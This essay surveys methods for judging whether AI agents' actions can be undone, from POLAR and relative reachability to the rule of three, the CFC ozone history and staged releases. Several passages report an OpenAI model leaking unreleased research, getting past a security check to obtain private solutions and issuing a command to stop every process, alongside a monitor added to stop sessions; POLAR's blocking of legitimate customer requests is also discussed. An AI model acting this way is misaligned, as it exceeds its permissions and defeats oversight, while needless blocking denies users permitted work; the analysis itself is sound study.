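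A registry can't give even "close tab" a single rating that is right for every page, because whether unsaved text can be recovered depends partly on the page. In tests that reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text in an editor with formatting. The browsers ran under somewhat different conditions, so the browser itself may not explain the whole difference between their results.

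To rate a tool correctly, the scheme's users therefore have to know all the tool's effects and options beforehand, what the system has saved, and who else might be using the same data. The classifier checks only that the operator has declared a way to recover. It does not make backups or merge files itself. The experiments excluded outside observers by design, so they did not test the condition that is hardest to check.

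### POLAR, which looks for a way back

A fixed class can't reflect the situation in which an agent uses a tool. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by searching for a way to reverse each call before the agent makes it. For each field of work, a person first writes a catalog of which tools reverse which others, under what conditions and with what loss. The program then reads the current state, such as a customer's bookings, and works backwards through the proposed actions, looking for a step that would reverse each one.

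Each reversing step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores *w*, the catalog writer's confidence in the entry. If the reversal works only under some condition, it scores *w* when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A step that leaves a loss, such as a fee, scores *w* × (1 − loss). An action that uses something up for good or affects an outside party scores 0. The whole sequence is only as good as its weakest step:

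score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. With *w* = 0.95, a step with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, while a step with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.76 and fails.

The researchers tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company, with 150 runs for each combination. The table gives the change in the average task score, which runs from 0 to 1, when POLAR was on.

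| Model | Airline | Retailer | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

POLAR helped in eight of the 18 combinations, with the largest gains for weaker models in the airline setting. The two models that did best in that setting without POLAR did worse with it. Part of this pattern may be statistical, since a model that happens to score badly without POLAR will seem to gain more from it. But a gate that blocks correct actions probably also hurts a capable model more, because more of its actions are correct.

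At the retailer, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may well have asked for even if they were hard to reverse. Of all 1,745 blocked calls, 910 could not be fully undone using the catalog, and 833 affected an outside party. The researchers did not determine how many of the blocked calls would have been harmful.

It is also unclear whether the search itself helped. In one test, Kang and colleagues accepted only exact reversals. The airline catalog contains none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the tested model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when POLAR used the full catalog. A weak model may do better on these airline tasks when nearly all its changes are blocked.

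POLAR depends on its catalog being complete. If an entry for a reversing step is missing, POLAR just blocks an action unnecessarily. A missing entry for an irreversible effect is more dangerous. For example, if the catalog lists cancelling as the reverse of booking but leaves out a message that the booking sends to another company, POLAR would let the booking through. POLAR also never runs the reversal to check that it works, so pairing Git's commit with the soft reset in the catalog would result in a high score for an undo that can lose merge information.

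### Changing the task halfway through

Zhai and colleagues classify actions for a different purpose, to help an agent cope when the user changes the request while it is working. Their *Revisable by Design* taxonomy has four classes. "Idempotent" actions change nothing outside the agent, reversible ones have an exact inverse, compensable ones have an acceptable remedy, and irreversible ones have neither. They describe a task by its reversibility ratio:

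ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all available tools

They argue that a low ratio makes a task harder to revise, however clever the agent is. If the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, remedying it will take some effort or expense. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can't satisfy the new request in full. Both claims follow from the definitions, so their reliability depends on whether the actions are labelled correctly.

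The ratio is a rougher guide, because it counts the tools an agent has rather than the times it uses each one. An agent with eight reversible tools out of ten has a ρ of 0.8 even if it spends the whole task sending emails, which can't be undone.

Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and cannot be exactly reversed. It goes back to just before that action, applies the remedy and continues from there. In one run, an agent had already sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user decided on an outdoor barbecue. The agent kept eight earlier steps, applied the remedy for the proposal and replanned the rest.

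The main experiment had 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, and another copy of a DeepSeek model graded the results from 1 to 5. The method scored 3.07, close to the 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again. It threw away an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for a restart. Ignoring the new request scored 1.99, and an agent that knew the final request from the beginning scored 3.79.

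The method saved steps but not computation. It used about 137,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run, while a restart used 117,000. Its score also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 2.07, which was lower than a restart (2.48) and no better than ignoring the user.

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, but Waghmare and Sufi would put the same email in R4 if it went to an outsider. Each classification is right for some emails. A correction is enough to fix a dinner invitation that gave the wrong place, but it can't undo the leak of a salary list. The right class depends on the email's content, but whoever labels the email tool has to choose a class before knowing what the emails will say.

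The method needs a correct label for every tool and a remedy for every compensable tool. The researchers tested it on simulated tools that they had labelled beforehand, so the agent never met an effect that the labels had missed.

### Relative reachability

The idea of making software avoid irreversible actions is older than these agents. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked on programs that learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever an action cut off states that the program could otherwise have reached. The penalty is

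*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the state used for comparison, and the sum runs over every state *x* in the set *S* of all possible states. *R*(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *s*, which is 1 if the program can get there and 0 if it can't. (Another version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.)

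Suppose the state of a room depends only on whether each of its three vases is whole or broken. There are 2³ = 8 possible states, and all of them are reachable while the vases are whole. After one vase breaks, four of the eight become unreachable, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After all three break, seven are unreachable, and the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. An older measure depended only on whether the program could return to the comparison state. Its penalty was the maximum of 1 in both cases, so once a program had broken one vase, breaking the others added no penalty.

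The choice of *s*′ matters as much as the formula. If *s*′ is the starting state, the program has an incentive to stop people from changing anything. In one simulated restaurant, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If *s*′ is instead the state that would exist had the program never acted, the program may undo what it was rewarded for doing. It earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt, then put the vase back on course to break, as it would have without the program. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared each state with what would have happened if the program had skipped only its latest action. This avoided both problems in their tests.

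The method requires a complete list of states, knowledge of which states lead to which others, and a simulation of what would have happened without the action. With 20 vases, there are about a million states and a trillion pairs of states to check. The researchers concede that the exact calculation is practical only in very small simulated worlds. In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a more general measure, attainable utility, which penalizes changes in how well a program could pursue a range of other goals.

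### Learning from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to estimate reversibility without a map of states or any labels. The method trains a neural network to tell which of two moments from a program's past experience came first. If the network is confident about the order, the method treats the change as irreversible. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls from a table is always whole before it is broken, so the order is obvious. A ball bounces back up, so a picture of it at table height could come from before or after the fall.

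The researchers proved a link between the two ideas. Suppose a program returns to its old state with probability φ after an action. In a randomly chosen pair of moments, one in the old state and one in the new state, the old state will come second with a probability of at least φ/2. So if the old state almost never comes second, the program almost never returns to it.

They used the estimate either to penalize irreversible actions or to block them. In a test of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a program that chose its moves at random, with those judged irreversible blocked, kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps. The better of two standard trained programs lasted at most 2,801.

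Penalizing irreversible moves suited Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can get them stuck against a wall. Only about 1% of moves are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that roughly half of all levels require at least one. Banning such moves would have made those levels unsolvable. With penalties, the program solved practically all of the 1,000 levels.

This method needs a lot of varied past experience, because it can treat a habitual order of actions as irreversible. If an agent always checks its email before opening the calendar, the network will learn that order and may predict that the agent can't go back to the email. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using programs that are still learning and vary their behavior.

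It can also make the opposite mistake if the record leaves something out. If an agent often publishes files and then deletes them, its folder switches back and forth between two states, like the ball. The network would rate publishing as reversible because the people who read the files do not appear in the record. Relative reachability makes the same mistake if the list of states covers the folder but not its readers.

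Later work has moved towards getting help or returning to an earlier state. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a program on states labelled as reversible or irreversible, so that it can call for help when it seems to be stuck. The 2021 method did not need these labels. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which cites the 2021 method, is a benchmark for programs that must learn without anyone resetting their surroundings between attempts.

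Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, combined a learned estimate of reversibility with an actual undo and tested each part alone. In a simple game where a program walks along a cliff, the undo alone reduced falls from 2.2 per game to 0.004. The penalty based on the learned estimate, used alone, made the program fall slightly more often than with no protection. In a taxi game, the penalty alone again did slightly worse than no protection, and nearly all the improvement came from the undo. But both were small computer games, in which the software can restore the previous position exactly and nobody outside has seen the move.

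## Why new kinds of action are the hardest to judge

Reversibility ratings are least reliable for new kinds of action, because an agent doing something for the first time has no record of past attempts to undo it. In a computer game, a programmer can build such a record by testing an undo thousands of times before relying on it.

Anyone who calls an action reversible is predicting that a repair will work if the action goes wrong. People trust such predictions mainly because similar repairs have worked before. A new kind of action has few or no similar repairs to learn from, so predictions about it have the least support, however confident the person making them may feel.

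This doesn't mean that new actions are usually irreversible. Most of them are probably harmless, but experience can't yet show which ones.

People judge a new action by comparing it with the nearest familiar one, and the choice of comparison can decide their conclusion. For example, someone who thinks of a model's weights as software will expect the developer to fix any problem with an update, while someone who thinks of them as a published book will expect the first edition to stay in circulation. Both comparisons are reasonable, but only the second predicts what happened to LLaMA, whose original weights stayed in circulation.

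Waghmare and Sufi's rule that an unrated tool gets R4 is sensible when experience is lacking, but an agent can also do something new with a familiar tool. For example, programmers open pull requests every day, but OpenAI's model used one to publish an unreleased system's research.

### The rule of three

Suppose each repair fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* repairs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1%, the chance of 300 successes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that record even less likely, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. In general, the limit is close to 3/*n*, which is why this is called the rule of three. The same rule gave the 7.5% limit for the image logs.

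| Successful repairs, with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With no trials, (1 − *p*)^0 equals 1 whatever *p* is, so the record is consistent with any failure rate. (The table uses the exact formula because the shortcut 3/*n* is too rough for very small *n*.) Someone who considers every failure rate equally likely will start with an estimate of 50%, but that number comes only from their assumption and gives no information about the repair.

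Even 300 trials can provide much less evidence than they seem to. If an agent's operator ran them all on one quiet afternoon, they provide little evidence about a busy day, when other people may be changing the same files. The operator must also watch each trial long enough to see a failure. Suppose hidden errors take 210 days on average to come to light, and the operator watches for 30. Under the exponential assumption used earlier, only 13% of failures would show up in that time. The 300 trials then count as about 40, and the limit rises from 1% to 7.5%.

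### Harms that nobody was looking for

A trial also gives evidence only about harms that someone would have noticed. The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans from the 1930s, shows how much harm a trial can miss.

Earlier refrigerators used gases that could poison a household if they leaked, such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, or gases that could catch fire. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated the new kind of gas to the American Chemical Society by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle. He was testing for the two known dangers, and later experience confirmed that the gas was much safer in both respects. If a million refrigerators had run without poisoning anyone, the rule of three would put the rate of poisoning below about three in a million. The same record would put no limit on damage to the ozone layer,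 because nobody was checking whether refrigerators harmed it.

The ozone layer is a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet light. Molina and Rowland (1974), in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, proposed that CFCs could reach it and destroy ozone there. According to a textbook published by Macmillan, chemists had designed the gases to be stable, and as a result they could stay in the air for 100 years or more. CFCs circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). This stability made them safe to use in a kitchen, but it also let them last long enough to reach the ozone layer. In the upper atmosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom speeds up the destruction of ozone without being used up, so it can do this repeatedly.

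Molina and Rowland worked this out from chemistry, without having seen any ozone loss, so theory can make up for some of the missing experience. But it did not prepare anyone for what British scientists reported in 1985, that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically every spring. Researchers had expected a slower loss spread over the whole globe. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere and oceans, clouds form high up in the very cold Antarctic air, and reactions with the cloud particles let chlorine destroy far more ozone there than elsewhere.

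Satellites had already recorded the change. Before 1979, nobody had measured less than 220 Dobson units, the standard unit for the amount of ozone overhead. NASA's records show a low of 194 in 1979, 173 in 1982 and 154 in 1983. But the software that processed the readings marked values below 180 as possible errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British team published. The limit of 180 was reasonable given all earlier measurements, but it failed because ozone had never fallen that low before.

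Countries agreed to phase out CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The treaty has worked well, but nobody can collect the gas that has already escaped, so repair mostly means waiting for it to break down. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) gives the dates from the official 2022 assessment. If countries keep their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA's November 2026 account puts the Antarctic recovery in the 2070s. The repair time *r* is around 80 years.

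The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements, mainly because of unusual weather. NOAA reports that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-destroying gas as in 2000. Recovery of the ozone layer will not undo the harm done in the meantime. *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), a short commentary on Rowland and Molina's later work, lists more skin cancer and more ultraviolet damage to other species among the expected effects of ozone loss.

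The treaty itself relied on a prediction that proved wrong. It exempted ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the exemption assumed only 0.5% would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the study's finding that about 3.6% now escapes. Negotiators had also expected this use to decline, but it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Together, these figures imply emissions about 19 times higher than constant use and a 0.5% leak would have produced. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

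Scientists now look for damage to the ozone layer in advance. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) describes the newest official assessment, which has an executive summary out and a full report due at the end of 2026. The assessment covers the effects of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by adding fine particles to the upper atmosphere. This is progress, because scientists can warn about ozone loss before anyone carries out the plan on a large scale. But they know to study ozone because of what happened with CFCs, and the assessment would probably not include a kind of damage that nobody has seen before.

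### Unknown reactions and unusual solutions

Laboratory trials reveal even less about how outsiders will react. An operator who deletes and restores the same file 300 times on an isolated computer has not tested what a stranger would do with it, because no stranger could read it.

The first reaction may also be a poor guide to later ones. The Philadelphia police could treat one false tip from an AI model as a curiosity. If thousands arrived, the police might stop accepting anonymous tips. That would also shut out witnesses who are afraid to give their names, and withdrawing the false tips would not bring those witnesses back.

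AI agents add another problem, because people often use them to find new solutions. The learned estimates of reversibility described earlier are based on a program's past experience, and an unusual solution is likely to fall outside that experience. The estimate may still come with a high confidence score, because the score won't necessarily fall when the situation is unfamiliar.

OpenAI found a related gap in its tests of the model that published PowerCool. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction. The new one often kept trying, so it took actions the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

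It also found that a series of steps could lead to something no user would have approved, even if each step looked acceptable. In one case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given, and got past a security check along the way. Rating each tool does little to prevent this, because an agent with 20 tools can use them in 3.2 million different five-step sequences, too many for anyone to try.

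Searching through many options makes mistakes in the ratings more likely to matter. Suppose an agent considers 100 irreversible ways of doing a task, and a filter correctly blocks each one 99% of the time. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An agent that tries only its first idea would rarely run into that mistake, but one that compares every option the filter allows will choose the wrongly approved action whenever it seems to work best, which might happen often if the safe options are slow or unavailable.

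Asking the agent whether its situation is new is not reliable. Mythos 5, for example, mistook the real internet for a simulation.

### What it is worth to wait

Uncertainty about whether an action can be undone is a reason to learn more before acting, if learning is possible. Two papers from 1974 gave formal support for this idea. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A government that leaves the area alone can still develop it next year, but if it develops the area now and then learns that the wilderness was worth more, it can't go back. They showed that the expected benefit of development should be reduced to reflect this lost choice, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry similarly found in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that planners who replace uncertain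 outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too readily.

The value they described is option value, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 60. Acting now is worth, on average,

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3.

That is positive, so an agent that only asks whether an action is worthwhile on average will go ahead. Now suppose a study costing 2 would reveal which outcome is coming. If the news is good, the agent acts and gains 10. If it is bad, the agent does nothing. Waiting is worth

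0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 2 = 7.

A reliable way to undo the action would be better still, because the agent could act at once without doing the study first. If undoing the action limited any loss to 5, the action would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5.

The comparison depends on how likely the undo is to work. Let *q* be that probability, and suppose that the full loss of 60 remains if the undo fails. Acting now is then worth

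9 − 0.1 × [5*q* + 60(1 − *q*)] = 3 + 5.5*q*.

This is more than 7 only if *q* is above 4/5.5, or about 73%. Someone with no record of the undo, who starts from 50%, would value acting now at 5.75 and should wait.

If the operator believes the undo works 95% of the time but the true figure is 30%, the agent acts now and gets 4.65 on average instead of the 7 it would get by waiting. The loss from the opposite mistake is about half as large, because the agent waits and gets 7 when it could have had about 8.2.

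The rule of three also shows how much experience would justify acting at once. Ten successful undos in a row are just enough to be confident that *q* is above 73%, because they put the failure rate below 26%. If the possible loss were 6,000 instead of 60, the undo could fail no more than 0.25% of the time, and the operator would need about 1,200 successes in a row. Someone could collect that many for an ordinary file edit in an afternoon, but nobody has 1,200 past releases of a dangerous model to learn from, and the first failure might be the loss that the trials were supposed to prevent.

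The example makes the decision-maker's task easier by treating the 10% chance of harm as known. For a new kind of action, that probability is also a guess.

### When waiting is the wrong choice

Waiting helps only if we learn something from it. Let *s* be the chance that the study reveals a harm if there is one, and suppose it never gives a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 1 + 6*s*. This equals the 7 in the example when *s* = 1, but only 1 when the study can't detect harm at all (*s* = 0), which is worse than the 3 from acting immediately. If the action can't be undone, waiting is better than acting immediately only when the study would catch more than a third of the harmful cases.

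If nobody has imagined the harm, a study probably won't find it either, so novelty lowers *s* as well as *q*. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses novelty as a reason to wait. A year's delay in 1930 would have revealed nothing about CFCs and ozone, because the relevant chemistry wasn't worked out until decades later. During that year, people would have kept using refrigerators that could poison them.

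By 1974 waiting had become much more valuable, because Molina and Rowland had described a specific mechanism that other scientists could test, and spray cans could be made to work without CFCs. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the Antarctic ozone loss. A pause is easiest to justify when someone can say which question they will use it to answer, and how. A general sense that more time would be safer is a much weaker reason, though it may still be enough when the possible loss is enormous.

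Another objection, from Sunstein, is that precautions can be irreversible too. A country that replaces its power stations to reduce emissions can't get the money back if the danger turns out to be small, and a country that delays can't take back its emissions if the danger turns out to be large. There is therefore option value in delaying the precaution as well as in taking it. In the example, the chance to gain 10 was still there after the study. If waiting meant losing more than 6, perhaps because the opportunity was disappearing, acting now would be better even with a perfect study.

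The PHP repair was one such case, because OVHcloud's engineers had no long record of how their own repairs for old versions behaved on customers' websites. Testing each repair for a month would have reduced the risk of breaking a site, but it would have left the servers open to attackers in the meantime. It is also usually easier to restore a broken website than to undo a data theft.

Caution can also block good discoveries. The OpenAI model that posted PowerCool had also disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI attributes both the model's usefulness and its unwanted actions to its persistence. A rule against anything unusual would probably have prevented both the disproof and the leak.

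But the two cases differ in how much harm a mistake would have done. Mathematicians can check a proof before anyone relies on it, and if it is wrong they have only lost some time. An operator can therefore let an agent explore strange ideas in a private workspace and require approval only for actions that would affect someone outside it. This would leave most of mathematics and much of programming unrestricted, though it would not protect every discovery, since some depend on experiments in the real world.

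Measurement could partly settle how much ordinary work such approvals would interrupt. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that agents currently pause too rarely because of how developers test them. They cite earlier work showing that some graders give zero points both to an agent that stops to ask and to one that leaks a user's credit card. Under such grading, an agent with even a 10% chance of guessing correctly scores better on average by guessing than by asking.

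Their alternative is a pause that blocks the agent's next step for a stated reason. The agent may lack a detail the tool requires, such as which employee named Sarah should get a bonus. It may be unable to confirm that its last action worked. Or it may be about to make a binding commitment the user has not approved. The agent then asks for the missing detail, makes one limited check or requests approval, and continues if it can.

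In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, the system blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of authorized scenarios usable. Whether it is worth using depends on how common hazards are. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are hazardous, and the system blocks 90% of those and 15% of the rest. It would stop nine hazardous actions and about 149 harmless ones, which is worthwhile if a hazardous action does at least 17 times as much damage as an unnecessary pause. Leaking customers' records easily does that much damage, but misplacing a calendar entry may not.

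The system is best at catching gaps that someone can specify in advance. When an agent asks for approval, it is supposed to state the consequences of the proposed action, but it can state only the ones it knows about. A person approving a new kind of action may have no better information than the agent.

### Small trials and staged release

A small trial avoids some of these problems because it can reveal a harm that nobody thought of. Suppose a new product injures one user in 1,000. A company that gives it to a million people at once will injure about 1,000 of them. If it starts with 100 users, it has only a 10% chance of seeing an injury, so it will probably go on to the next stage. With 10,000 users it can expect about ten injuries and is almost certain to see at least one. If someone notices the injuries and the company stops there, about 990 fewer people will be injured.

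Proceeding in stages works best for harms that appear quickly. A company that waits a month between stages will not discover an injury that takes ten years to develop.

OpenAI first gave its long-running model to a limited group of employees, then paused access after seeing failures that its tests had missed. It turned those failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran.

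OpenAI reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging, but a few weeks of limited use can rule out only fairly common failures. The replay also used situations like the ones that had guided the new safeguards, so it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of failure.

The trial had one failure that a pause could not repair. OpenAI had limited who could use the model, but PowerCool still reached outsiders. Keeping a trial small limits the damage only if the effects stay with the participants.

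Anything that can be copied breaks that condition. A trial with a single self-copying program does not stay small if the copies keep doubling, as in the earlier worm example. The number of initial users also matters little for released weights. Meta gave its model to approved researchers first, in effect the first stage of a staged release, but after a week one leaked copy made the model available to everyone.

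Other people can also end a staged release by building the same thing themselves. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. Because OpenAI feared misuse, it published only the smallest of four versions and planned to watch for problems before releasing the others. In August, two graduate students used about $50,000 worth of computing to train a model the same size as the largest version, and published it. OpenAI released its largest version in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers some time to study the smaller versions, but after August OpenAI no longer controlled when the public would get a model as large as its largest.

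Biologists face the same difficulty with gene drives, which are genetic changes engineered so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit them, instead of the usual half. A drive that spread through wild mosquitoes could help eliminate malaria. But a field trial on a few hundred mosquitoes might not stay small, because each generation could carry the change further. In 2018, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues concluded from a mathematical model that even a small release of the most common design would probably spread to most populations connected to the original one.

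Researchers have also proposed gene drives that stop spreading on their own. In a "daisy chain" drive, each genetic element depends on the one before it to spread, and the first is inherited in the ordinary way. As the first element becomes rarer, the next loses its advantage, and the spread eventually stops. If this limit works as planned, a small outdoor trial would be possible again. Researchers can first test the limit over many generations in closed cages, where a failure would affect only the insects inside.
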